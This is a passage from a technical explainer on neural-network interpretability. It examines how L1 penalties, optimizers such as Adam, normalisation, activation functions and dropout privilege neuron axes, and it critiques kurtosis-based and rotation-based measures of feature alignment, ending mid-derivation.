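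Having as many neurons as features removes the shortage of space, but with 256 features the expected number of incidental polysemantic neurons falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature. As an alternative, *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming ones and then training further, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature. The post doesn't report a test of this.

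### What the penalty contributes

In the comments, a reader asked why the L1 penalty was needed. Benign collisions do not increase the loss on this training data with or without the penalty, and the reader expected an unpenalised network to be even more polysemantic.

Lecomte agreed that without the penalty every neuron would respond to every feature, but questioned whether "polysemantic" was the right word for this. Without the penalty, the network has the same rotational symmetry as the simplest toy model of Elhage and colleagues, so counting how many features a neuron responds to means little until the penalty privileges the neuron axes. The reader accepted this explanation.

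The symmetry also makes it easier to attribute the alignment to the L1 penalty than in the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, where a change of bias or learning rate could replace the penalty. Here, the unpenalised network has no ReLU on its hidden layer and starts from Gaussian weights, which have no preferred axes. Its expected rotation gap under plain gradient descent is zero, so the penalty causes all of the alignment. The penalty also produces the monosemantic neurons, which make up 128 of the 192 in use at m = 256. The unpenalised network has none, so it would be misleading to describe the penalty simply as a cause of polysemanticity.

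In their workshop paper, Lecomte et al. identify neural noise as a second cause of incidental polysemanticity. According to the post, L1 penalties are uncommon in modern networks and are not the main reason their axes are privileged. Most of those networks apply a ReLU or a similar function to the hidden layer. A ReLU would block the kind of sharing described here because it removes the negative activation that represents the second feature. Two features could still share a neuron harmlessly if they never occurred in the same context and the network could use that context to tell them apart.

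### Features that occur together

The same reader's more serious objection was that the result depends on no two features ever being present on the same input. The reader expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, probably to zero, if each feature were present independently with a high enough probability and training lasted long enough. Lecomte agreed that the result was sensitive to this assumption but thought the assumption was fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. He also agreed that it would be good to test.

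A short calculation supports part of the objection. Two features that share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 cancel when both are present, which gives a squared error of 2. If each feature is present independently with probability p, this adds 2p² to the average loss, or 0.005 at p = 0.05. Separate neurons would avoid the error but add an L1 penalty of 2λ on those inputs, so they give a lower loss whenever λ is below 1. Sharing therefore no longer has the lowest loss, even if the features rarely occur together.

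That doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will separate the features. To move one of them to an idle neuron, training has to grow a weight there from zero. A small weight ε adds a penalty proportional to ε but reduces the reconstruction error only in proportion to ε², so the first step raises the loss. Once two features share a neuron, longer training may not separate them, although noise could carry the weight over this barrier if λ is small. Co-occurrence might have more effect early in training, before most of the weights have shrunk to zero.

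No published experiment seems to vary co-occurrence in this exact model. The closest later work is *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024), which studies networks with nonnegative activations and a loss that penalises squared activations and squared weights. It derives the conditions under which each neuron in the best linear autoencoder of this kind depends on only one input variable.

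The argument depends on the bias a neuron needs to keep its activity from falling below zero. Take two uncorrelated variables that range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons need a bias of 1 each, for a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. If both variables can be −1 at once, a neuron that adds them needs a bias of 2, for a penalty of 4, so separate neurons have the lower penalty. If the data never contain both low values together and the sum never falls below −1, a bias of 1 is enough, and the mixed neuron has the lower penalty. In one experiment, removing a single data point at a corner of the distribution turned a representation with one variable per neuron into a mixed one.

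The same tendency appeared in nonlinear networks. One network received an image with a single bright pixel and had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and where in that region it was. When the two answers were independent, the hidden neurons specialised in one or the other. Excluding combinations of extreme values made the neurons much more mixed. Introducing correlations without excluding any combination had less effect, even when the statistical dependence was equally strong. The specialisation disappeared without the constraints on activations and weights. A squared penalty doesn't favour any axes on its own, so the ban on negative activations must tie the variables to neurons.

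Lecomte and colleagues' training data never contains both features at once. Dorrell and colleagues' results make it plausible that including such examples would favour separate neurons, as the reader predicted. However, their theory describes the best possible solution, while incidental polysemanticity concerns the solution training reaches. The neurons in their theory also can't represent two features with opposite signs.

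Work on sparse autoencoders gives the opposite result for features that often occur together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data with n = 256 features and varied a measure of co-occurrence. The hidden units clearly matched the true features only when this measure was below 1/√n, or about 0.06. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* also traces mixed units to co-occurrence and finds that they can occur even in narrow autoencoders.

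The two effects are compatible because they involve different kinds of sharing. Features that never occur together can use opposite signs of one neuron without loss, but occasional co-occurrence causes reconstruction errors. When features nearly always occur together, a sparsity penalty favours representing them with one active unit instead of two. Increasing co-occurrence could therefore first reduce polysemanticity and later raise it, so an experiment at a single co-occurrence frequency would not settle the reader's objection.

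## Kurtosis in the transformer residual stream

Researchers who study trained language models have no list of true features to check neurons against, so they often use kurtosis instead. In its best-known application, the values in a language model trained without a sparsity penalty were far above 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian.

### One formula, two measurements

For a set of numbers x with mean μ, kurtosis is

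K = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / [mean of (x − μ)²]².

The fourth power gives extreme values most of the weight. Adding a constant to every number, or multiplying every number by a nonzero constant, leaves K unchanged. Some papers subtract 3 from K, so that a Gaussian has a value of zero, and call the result excess kurtosis.

Suppose a table records a layer's activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Kurtosis across coordinates is computed over a single row and is high when a few neurons have much larger activations than the rest. Kurtosis across inputs is computed over a single column and is high when a neuron has small activations on most inputs and very large ones on a few. Kurtosis can be very high across coordinates but low across inputs, for example when one neuron's activation stays close to 100 on every input while all the others fluctuate around zero.

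Both versions have limits that affect comparisons between models. In a row of d coordinates, kurtosis can't exceed about d, which it reaches when only one coordinate is nonzero. For d = 1,280, the maximum is 1,278. So a wider model can reach a higher value with the same kind of outlier.

The kurtosis of a column depends on how common the feature is. A neuron whose activation is 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. This is 98 when p is 1%, but only 1 when p is 50%. When p is between about 21% and 79%, it is below 3, the kurtosis of Gaussian noise, so a random rotation would raise the score of a neuron perfectly aligned with such a common feature. A neuron that fires on one input in 10,000, always at the same strength, scores 9,998 even if it does nothing useful, so a few nearly dead neurons can dominate a layer's average.

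### Why random directions should give 3

The residual stream is the vector that a transformer carries for each token from one layer to the next. Each layer reads the stream through weight matrices and adds its output back through another matrix. No activation function acts on the stream's coordinates, so its axes should be as arbitrary as the hidden axes of the simplest toy model of superposition, and features should be no more likely to align with them than with any other directions.

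Elhage and colleagues worked out what kurtosis across coordinates should be if features have no such preference. Drawing an independent Gaussian number for each coordinate and rescaling the vector to length 1 gives a random direction. A feature with a random direction therefore contributes roughly Gaussian numbers to the coordinates, multiplied by the feature's strength. Sums of these numbers across features are also roughly Gaussian, so the coordinates of one activation vector should look like a sample from a Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3, however sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues estimated a layer's kurtosis by averaging it over many tokens.

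They pointed out that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out a privileged basis, even though a kurtosis above 3 implies one. It could also occur in a privileged basis if the features' strengths were Gaussian, which they considered unlikely because they expected many features to be sparse.

A kurtosis above 3 also doesn't prove that any feature lies on an axis. For example, a vector might have 1,280 independent Gaussian coordinates, 20 of which have ten times the standard deviation of the others. Across coordinates, the average squared value is (1,260 + 20 × 100)/1,280, or 2.55, and the average fourth power is 3 × (1,260 + 20 × 10,000)/1,280, or 472. The kurtosis is 472/2.55², about 73. (Computing it for each vector separately and then averaging gives about 64.) This layer has special axes but no sparse feature, and every neuron has a kurtosis of exactly 3 across inputs. Dividing each coordinate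 by its own standard deviation brings the kurtosis across coordinates back to 3, so this standardisation is a useful check on any high reading.

### Heavy tails in a model with no sparsity penalty

The experiments followed up on Tim Dettmers's finding that some residual-stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues looked for such outliers in a 200-million-parameter model with a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its absolute value exceeded 6 on any token in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions, and the number increased with depth.

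A cut-off of 6 is arbitrary and depends on the overall scale of the activations, which is one reason they turned to kurtosis. The kurtosis across coordinates was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations.

That second result confirms that the measure works, but it would have been the same for nearly any model. A random rotation sends any vector to a random direction, whose coordinates are approximately Gaussian. Kurtosis across coordinates therefore always averages close to 3 under random rotations, and the rotation gap is about the original value minus 3. Rotation is more informative for kurtosis across inputs, where the rotated value depends on the data.

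One possible cause of the axes' special role was LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, rescales the vector and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with an altered version that subtracts no mean and uses one learned factor for all coordinates, so it works identically in any rotated basis. The model performed as well as the original, and the tails of its residual stream activations were, if anything, heavier.

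Another possible explanation was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might make it useful to keep large and small values in separate coordinates. To test this, they rotated the residual stream of the altered model after training and adjusted all its weight matrices to match. On average, this raised the loss by a tiny amount compared with the baseline of 3.02 nats, and different random seeds produced much larger changes, so the trained model did not depend on its original axes.

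They then trained two models with random rotations. The first applied a single rotation whenever a layer read from the residual stream, and its inverse whenever a layer wrote back, so all layers computed in the same basis but the stream used a different one. The second used a different rotation for every read and write, so no two layers shared a basis. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

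The difference appeared in the activations as the layers received them, after the rotation. With one shared rotation, the heavy tails returned, about as strong as in the ordinary model. With independent rotations, only small tails remained, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore appear in whatever basis the layers compute in, and most of the effect requires many layers to use the same basis.

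### Testing the Adam explanation

The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the optimizer that trained the model. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. Each weight therefore gets its own step size, which makes the update depend on the axes used to describe the weights. On the first step, for example, Adam uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. A gradient of (1, 0.1) gives a step proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78), and the step is again (1, 1). Converted back to the original axes, that step is (1.41, 0). Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves along the gradient, so rotating the axes doesn't change its step.

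Elhage and colleagues did not test the explanation directly and warned that an unidentified mechanism might also contribute. Later experiments compared Adam with SGD. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making networks easier to run at low numerical precision, cites one in which excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed much lower under SGD. The same 12-million-parameter model was trained with each optimizer on simple children's stories until it reached the same loss. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps.

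Comparing Adam with SGD changes more than the role of the axes, because the two optimizers also differ in speed and may reach different solutions. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *From Attention to Activation* with an optimizer they called OrthoAdam. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, applies Adam's calculation in the rotated axes, and rotates the resulting step back. Adam's calculation therefore no longer uses the axes in which the model stores its weights.

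They tested this on language models with 130 million parameters, measuring kurtosis across coordinates. They also varied the normalisation and the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Their modified softmax lets the weights add up to less than 1, so an attention head can attend to nothing. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Like Adam, the RMSProp optimizer scales each step by the recent size of the gradient, but it doesn't average the gradient itself.

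| Optimizer | Learned normalisation scale | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | Modified | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | One for all | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One for all | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One for all | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One for all | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
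| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |

The SGD models were trained for eight times as long as the others. SGD with momentum reached the lowest perplexity in the table, so its low kurtosis can't be caused by poor training. Comparing Adam with OrthoAdam gives the cleanest evidence, since perplexity hardly changed while kurtosis fell from 140 with Adam to 3 with OrthoAdam.

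In the last two rows, kurtosis stayed high with a separate normalisation scale for each coordinate, even though the optimizer no longer favoured the axes. Adam's use of the axes and the separate scales are each enough to produce heavy tails, so removing only one leaves kurtosis high, and testing them one at a time could wrongly rule out both. This also explains why Elhage and colleagues saw no improvement when they changed the normalisation but kept Adam.

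Results for the ordinary softmax are harder to interpret. In longer training runs with models of the same size, Kaul and colleagues reported kurtosis separately for the first token and later tokens. OrthoAdam alone reduced it from 141.5 to 20.2 for later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 for the first token. Adding the modified softmax reduced the first token's kurtosis to 10. Kaul and colleagues attribute the first token's unusual role to attention heads that must put their weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. This could explain why the first token's activations are extreme, but not why they are concentrated on coordinate axes, because attention scores stay the same when the residual stream and its weight matrices rotate together.

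Kurtosis also depends on the data or the task. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found far lower kurtosis in vision transformers than in language models of similar size. Width does not obviously explain the difference, because a simpler image network with a 1,024-dimensional residual stream also had much lower kurtosis than a language model with 768 dimensions. Kurtosis measured in one kind of model is therefore a poor baseline for another.

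A language model trained with Adam may have a kurtosis in the hundreds even without a sparsity penalty. A control model trained without the penalty therefore needs the same optimizer, normalisation and softmax as the penalised model.

### What the outlier coordinates represent

These experiments show what makes certain axes special, but not whether those axes carry recognisable features. The available evidence suggests that the largest outliers do not carry such features. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates were outliers whatever text the model received, and hypothesised that those coordinates correspond to no meaningful feature of the input. A sparse feature should instead have a large activation on a few inputs and a small one on the rest.

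Their simplified model of an activation vector makes the same assumption. The vector has one large coordinate plus Gaussian noise in all d coordinates, and its kurtosis grows in proportion to d. In their trained models, first-token kurtosis rose from 314 at 60 million parameters to 1,657 at 1.4 billion. A larger model can therefore score higher because it is wider, even if no more of its features lie on axes.

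The outliers are also unnecessary for good predictions. At 1.4 billion parameters, using OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together lowered the kurtosis of tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0, while perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3. *S2D* argues that the dominant directions in a network's weights encode meaningful information and that only their extreme size is an artefact of the optimizer. If so, one could remove the outliers and keep the information, but kurtosis would have been measuring the artefact.

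Kurtosis along fixed axes also can't detect structure whose direction changes from one token to the next. In a 2026 post, Guda argues that privilege should not refer only to fixed coordinates, and studies the direction associated with the token that the model is about to predict. In the models he examined, this direction was 84 to 87 degrees from the axes along which activations varied most. Such large angles are not very surprising, because two random directions in 2,880 dimensions, the narrowest stream he studied, are typically about 89 degrees apart. His interventions provide stronger evidence. When he scrambled the high-variance directions left after removing the predicted token's direction, the generated text usually changed at the first or second token. When he scrambled a random subspace, it changed at around the 23rd.

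### Heavy tails across inputs

Kurtosis across inputs is closer to what researchers want to know about a neuron, because a neuron that responds to one rare feature has heavy-tailed activations. Mixing features makes the tails lighter. Suppose a layer contains d independent sources, each with a variance of 1 and an excess kurtosis of κ. Along a unit vector with entries u₁ to u_d, the excess kurtosis is κ times the sum of the uᵢ⁴. For a random direction, this sum averages 3/(d + 2), so the excess kurtosis is about 3κ/(d + 2). With κ = 100 and d = 1,280, the kurtosis (excess kurtosis plus 3) is 103 for a neuron aligned with one source and about 3.2 for a random direction.

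This would make kurtosis an excellent measure of alignment if real features were independent and differed in no other way. Even then, it would not distinguish a neuron that represents one feature from a neuron that represents a few. A neuron that mixes ten of these sources equally is polysemantic, but its kurtosis is 13 (an excess of 10), far above the Gaussian value of 3.

Neuroscientists had already disagreed about whether high kurtosis indicates a sparse code. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, treated it as the sign of a sparse visual code. He applied filters to 55 natural scenes and found that response kurtosis peaked when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Critics offered a simpler explanation. Because contrast varies from place to place in natural images, almost any filter that ignores uniform brightness produces heavy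 tails, with many small responses and some very large ones. Of the filters they tested, the one with the highest kurtosis simply took the difference between two neighbouring pixels, and it had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio.

Variation in scale can produce heavy tails without any other structure. For example, if each input produces a vector of Gaussian noise, multiplied by 1 on 90% of inputs and by 5 on the other 10%, the kurtosis across inputs is 3 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 625)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 25)², or about 16. It is the same along every direction, so no axes are special. Activations in a language model could have heavy tails for this reason if some tokens produced longer vectors than others. In this example, the rotation gap is correctly zero, and rescaling every vector to the same length would remove the tails.

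Researchers in the sparse-coding debate also confused two uses of kurtosis. According to Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), they often wanted to know how few neurons respond to a given image but measured how selectively each neuron responds across many images, apparently treating the two as interchangeable. Other researchers compared the measures on several simulated visual codes and found no correlation between them. Codes with high kurtosis across inputs, which many had assumed would keep few neurons active, had rather low sparseness across the population. An L1 penalty or top-k selection affects how many neurons are active at once, so kurtosis across inputs may not measure its effect.

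### Lowering a bias raises kurtosis

A shared scale does not by itself produce a rotation gap, but an activation function can, even when no features align with neurons. Suppose each neuron in a layer receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and applies a ReLU. The noise contains no features that could align with the neurons, but the ReLU's output still has a kurtosis of about 5.4 across inputs. Lowering every bias by one standard deviation raises the kurtosis to about 23. The table extends this example to a layer of 1,280 neurons, using the formula for mixed sources to estimate the average kurtosis after random rotation.

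| Bias, in standard deviations | Inputs on which a neuron fires | Kurtosis in the neuron basis | Average after random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.4 | 3.01 |
| −1 | 16% | 22.9 | 3.05 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 192 | 3.44 |

The rotation gap grows from about 2 to about 189 while the neurons' weights stay the same. An L1 penalty that only lowered biases would produce the same readings, and so could the negative starting biases that Jermyn and colleagues used without a penalty. Comparison with the unpenalised twin doesn't rule this out if the twin's biases can settle at higher values. The experimenter would be right to conclude that the penalty raised the rotation gap, but wrong to infer that it aligned any features.

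Measuring each neuron's weighted input before the ReLU avoids much of this problem. The bias only adds a constant to that input, which doesn't change its kurtosis, so the kurtosis would be 3 in all three rows of the table. If the penalty has turned a neuron's weights towards a rare feature, the kurtosis of the weighted input should rise, though a shared scale would also raise it. Alternatively, one can replace the weighted inputs with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, apply the same ReLU, and subtract the resulting kurtosis from the kurtosis that the real inputs produce.

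### Searching for directions with high kurtosis

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses kurtosis to choose new axes rather than to judge those a network already has. Its method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weights into several directions, each meant to represent one concept. ROTATE needs no input data because it measures kurtosis across the model's vocabulary instead of across inputs or coordinates.

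Each neuron reads from the residual stream through some weight vectors and writes back through another. Multiplying one of these vectors by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final activations into predictions, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to zero, the scores have high excess kurtosis. Avrahamy and colleagues compared ordinary neurons with "concept vectors", neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of neurons randomly sampled from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B.

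Starting from a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(v, w),

where K is the excess kurtosis of v's token scores. The first term rewards heavy tails, and the rest penalises v for moving away from w. Although the method is named for rotations, it obtains v by reflecting w, which makes little practical difference because a reflection can turn w into any other vector of equal length. After each search, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and starts again, up to 50 times per weight vector. It calls the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

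To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if its neuron responded significantly more strongly to the sentences that fitted. Depending on the model and layer, between 46% and 71% of channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% for features from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. The baseline is important because the test, despite its nominal 5% significance level, evidently passes far more than 5% of random descriptions.

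In another test, a language model was given a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the correct description from five. It did so 49% to 60% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the description counted as correct came from whichever of the neuron's channels best matched that text, while the other four came from other neurons at random. With 50 channels to choose from, even unrelated ones might beat chance. A stricter baseline would choose the best match from 50 channels of a different neuron.

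### What the search would find in noise

Kurtosis is sensitive to single extreme values, and a search over directions can create one by choosing a direction that points at one token's vector in the unembedding matrix. If the matrix were independent Gaussian noise with 2,304 dimensions and 256,000 tokens, roughly the dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, one of the models that Avrahamy and colleagues studied, a random direction would give Gaussian token scores and a kurtosis of 3. A direction that points at one token's vector would give that token a score of about √2,304, or 48 standard deviations, which would raise the kurtosis to about 23.

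In general, a search for the direction with the highest kurtosis can reach about 3 + d²/n on n samples of pure noise in d dimensions. This also applies to the optimal rotation that some studies use as a ceiling for kurtosis across inputs. Elhage and colleagues counted outliers in a batch of 131,072 tokens. With that many tokens and 1,280 dimensions, a direction pointing at one activation vector would have a kurtosis of about 15 even if the activations were noise. Testing that direction on fresh inputs would bring the kurtosis back to 3, so a ceiling is credible only if it holds on inputs that the search didn't use.

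ROTATE's second term keeps v near the original weights, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. In the noise example, a vector can keep a cosine of 0.6 with w and still lean far enough towards one token to have a kurtosis of about 11. The search is even more likely to end at tokens with unusually long vectors. Doubling the length of one token's vector multiplies its contribution by 16 and takes the kurtosis above 300 when v points straight at it. Avrahamy and colleagues found that their searches often ended at "glitch tokens", which are undertrained and have vectors of extreme length, until they masked the known ones in advance.

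In a real vocabulary, words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a direction that points at "ride" will probably also give high scores to "riding" and "rides". A channel's top-scoring words can therefore be closely related because of how the vocabulary is arranged, even if the neuron has little to do with them. This similarity makes the results look more convincing without necessarily making them more reliable.

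One of the paper's checks fits this possibility. For 20 neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues looked up where each channel's top 50 tokens ranked in the neuron's original scores. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the 128,000 expected for random tokens, and 97.1% of the tokens were outside the top 200. Most of these tokens therefore had no particular connection to the neuron's original scores, although Avrahamy and colleagues took the result as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens that the original scores do not reveal. The other 2.9% were in the top 200, about 37 times the share expected by chance, so the search is not finding only noise.

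Other results also count against noise as the only explanation. Four runs from different starting points found similar channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs, but the runs shared a vocabulary, so they would also have shared its strongest attractors. The median kurtosis of neurons in OLMo-2-7B was near the Gaussian value at initialisation and rose sharply early in training. The unembedding matrix was also changing then, so part of that rise may come from the vocabulary. The sentence test is better evidence because it measures how the neuron responds to text.

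FastICA, a standard algorithm for separating mixed signals, also maximised kurtosis in this comparison, but it searched among the token vectors most similar to the neuron's weights. Only 25% of its components passed the sentence test, and its descriptions matched 18% of texts, slightly below chance. High kurtosis was therefore not enough to make FastICA's components informative, so ROTATE's channels must be informative partly because the method is anchored to the neuron's weights or because of how it masks tokens. Running ROTATE on random vectors of the same length as real neuron weights, with the same trained vocabulary, would show how much kurtosis and how many plausible channels the search can produce without a real neuron.

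## Small networks whose special axes are moved

To test whether part of a network's design aligns features with the neuron axes, an experimenter can change which axes that part favours, retrain the network and check whether the features move to the new axes. This is a stronger test than comparing networks with and without the suspected cause, because a higher learning rate or a lower bias can also raise alignment with the neurons, but neither would align features with randomly chosen axes. Elhage and colleagues used this principle when they inserted rotations into transformers. George Bird's *The Spotlight Resonance Method* applied it to the activation function of much smaller networks.

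### Turning the activation function

Networks normally apply tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, to each neuron separately. Bird instead applied it along other directions b₁, b₂, and so on. When these are perpendicular, the function is

σ(x) = Σᵢ tanh(bᵢ·x) bᵢ = Rᵀ tanh(Rx),

where the rows of R are the new directions. If R is the identity matrix, this is ordinary tanh.

The main experiment used an autoencoder trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The autoencoder's hidden layer had 24 neurons and 48 privileged directions, which were the positive and negative directions of 24 new axes. No activation function acted on the data before this layer, so any clustering had to come from the learned weights rather than from tanh reshaping the activations directly.

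Bird removed the other likely causes of alignment. He used no normalisation and no regularisation, including L1 penalties and dropout. He drew the initial weights from a normal distribution and trained with momentum gradient descent instead of Adam. He chose reconstruction over classification because a classifier's outputs have their own special axes, one per class.

### The sweeping cone

The spotlight resonance method takes two privileged directions and turns a unit vector u(θ) through a full circle in the plane they define. At each angle θ, it computes the fraction of activation vectors that point in nearly the same direction as u:

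f(θ) = share of activation vectors h with h·u(θ)/‖h‖ ≥ ε.

Bird set ε to 0.9, which gives a cone reaching about 26 degrees to each side of u. An activation vector inside the cone has at least 81% of its squared length along u.

If every activation lay on a privileged axis, f would peak whenever the cone passed an axis with activations on it. It would fall to zero halfway between perpendicular axes, where the cosine with each axis is only 0.71. Peaks at the privileged directions therefore indicate alignment, and peaks between them indicate that activations avoid those directions. Bird repeated the sweep for every pair of directions and compared the curves with a reference obtained by applying the method to the privileged directions themselves.

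The fractions were very low before training and oscillated in step with the reference afterward. The untrained network is a weak control because almost any data without clusters would give fractions near zero. If activations pointed in uniformly random directions in 24 dimensions, only about one in two billion would fall inside a given cone, so we would expect none of the 10,000 MNIST test images to land there.

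A better control measures the same trained network along different axes. Bird did this with a network of 10 neurons and 20 privileged directions. Random axes gave no signal, and the neuron axes gave one small peak, which he considered insignificant. Only the privileged axes gave a clear oscillation, so the activations had aligned with the directions set by the activation function rather than with the neurons.

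### What had moved

The method measures the directions of activations, which can differ from the directions of features. In the main experiment, the oscillation covered about 90% of the images in some planes and was close to zero in many others. Cones around perpendicular axes don't overlap at this width, so if one cone contains 90% of the images, the others together contain at most 10%. That cone's direction probably represents something nearly all the images share. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so training may have aligned the average activation vector with an axis without aligning any feature that distinguishes digits. Subtracting the average before the sweep would test this.

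Other results in the paper suggest that some distinguishing features did align. In a larger network trained on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, activations pointed one way along a privileged direction for ships and aeroplanes and the opposite way for frogs and horses. A shared average can't explain these opposite signs. However, Bird hand-picked the planes that show this pattern, and he acknowledged that his interpretation of the direction as separating woodland from sky and water was subjective.

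Activations can also cluster away from privileged directions. With 25 evenly spread directions in 24 dimensions, this happened in small networks, while the activations of larger networks clustered around the directions. Bird also had to widen the cone to detect some effects, lowering ε to 0.6 for a network with 96 directions. Widening the cone until a signal appears makes false positives more likely, so random axes need to be tested over the same range of widths.

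In a follow-up study, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird (2025) compared ordinary tanh with a version that has no special axes, tanh(‖x‖)x/‖x‖, which changes only a vector's length. The two functions agree on the neuron axes. Representations tended to form discrete clusters with ordinary tanh and to stay continuous with the other version. After the earlier experiment showed where clusters form, this one showed that they depend on the function having special axes.

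None of these networks had a sparsity mechanism, so an activation function can produce the alignment that researchers hope to get from a sparsity penalty. In an ordinary network, the activation function and the penalty favour the same axes.

### Dropout as a rival cause

Dropout sets each activation to zero with a fixed probability at every training step. It treats neurons separately, so it too can privilege their axes. In an informal experiment posted on a forum, a machine-learning practitioner added dropout to the hidden layer of the simplest toy model of superposition, whose loss otherwise doesn't depend on the choice of hidden axes. The practitioner trained many networks with two hidden neurons and recorded the direction of each network's longest feature vector.

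Without dropout, these directions spread evenly around the circle. When each feature was present on 20% of inputs, low dropout rates made the directions avoid the axes, while rates above roughly 50% made them align with the axes. The effect was much weaker or absent when features were common.

A small calculation shows why dropout can push features either toward or away from the neuron axes. Suppose four features form two opposite pairs, the pairs are perpendicular, and only one feature is present at a time. With the pairs on the axes and a dropout rate of 50%, the network loses the feature completely half the time, for an average squared error of 0.5. If we turn the pairs by 45 degrees, losing one neuron still leaves half the signal, and the error on that feature falls to 0.375. But the remaining activation now partly resembles a perpendicular feature, which adds 0.125. With no biases, the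 two arrangements have equal total error at every dropout rate, so which one dropout favors must depend on other details, such as the biases and how often features occur together.

Networks trained with and without the penalty therefore need the same dropout rate, preferably zero. One could also move dropout's axes. *Data Dropout in Arbitrary Basis for Deep Network Regularization* (2017) describes a version that randomly deletes an input's components along chosen directions instead of deleting its coordinates. Its simulations drew new directions after every epoch (one pass through the training data), but a test of alignment would have to keep them fixed.

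### Correcting for the untrained network

Untrained networks are not always as neutral as the one in Bird's main experiment. In *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, Freedman and Mulligan (2025) measured alignment with a ratio that was already high before training. Their networks had three inputs, one hidden layer of up to 32 GELU neurons and no explicit regularisation.

For each input, they computed the Jacobian J, a matrix of how fast each hidden activation changes with each input variable. They then took its k × k minors, which are the determinants of all blocks made of k rows and k columns. With k = 1, these are single entries. With k = 3, a large minor means that three neurons respond strongly, and in different ways, to the three inputs. The random rotation ratio is

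r = (largest absolute minor of J) / (average largest absolute minor of RJ),

where the average covers 400 random rotations R of the hidden axes. They averaged r over all inputs.

A perfectly aligned example with seven neurons had ratios of 1.48, 1.80 and 2.61 for k = 1, 2 and 3. For a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, the ratio should average exactly 1, because rotating the matrix doesn't change its distribution. The Gaussian example gave 0.99, 0.82 and 0.84, so the ratio for a single matrix can differ substantially from 1 by chance.

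The untrained networks had ratios of about k, or roughly 3 for k = 3, which is higher than in the perfectly aligned example. This is probably because the GELU activation function almost switches off some neurons and not others, even when the weights are random. Freedman and Mulligan therefore divided each trained network's ratio by its value at initialisation. For k = 1, the result was close to 1 whatever the network had learned. For k = 2 and 3, it was noticeably higher in networks that had learned a product of three sine waves than in networks trained on a linear function or on random targets.

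This correction removes only the alignment that exists before training. The networks were trained with Adam, so the increase during training could come from the optimiser, the activation function or the task.

They also moved the axes of the task by training networks on ten rotated copies of the sine function. The normalised ratio was roughly ten times smaller, but still above 1. Rotating the inputs leaves every 3 × 3 minor unchanged, so for k = 3 such a fall can't be an artefact of the measure. Either Adam's axes or the cube-shaped range of the inputs could have kept the ratio above 1, since neither rotated with the target function.

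### Moving an L1 penalty

The same design works for a sparsity mechanism. We replace the penalty λ‖h‖₁ with λ‖Rh‖₁, where R is a fixed rotation, so the penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute activations along R's rows. If the penalty causes the alignment, the features should align with those rows.

With a linear hidden layer, we can prove that they do. Let h = Ax be the hidden activations and y = Bh the output. With the ordinary penalty, the loss is

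L(A, B) = E(BA) + λ · mean ‖Ax‖₁,

where E is the prediction error, which depends only on the product BA. With the moved penalty, it is

L_R(A, B) = E(BA) + λ · mean ‖RAx‖₁.

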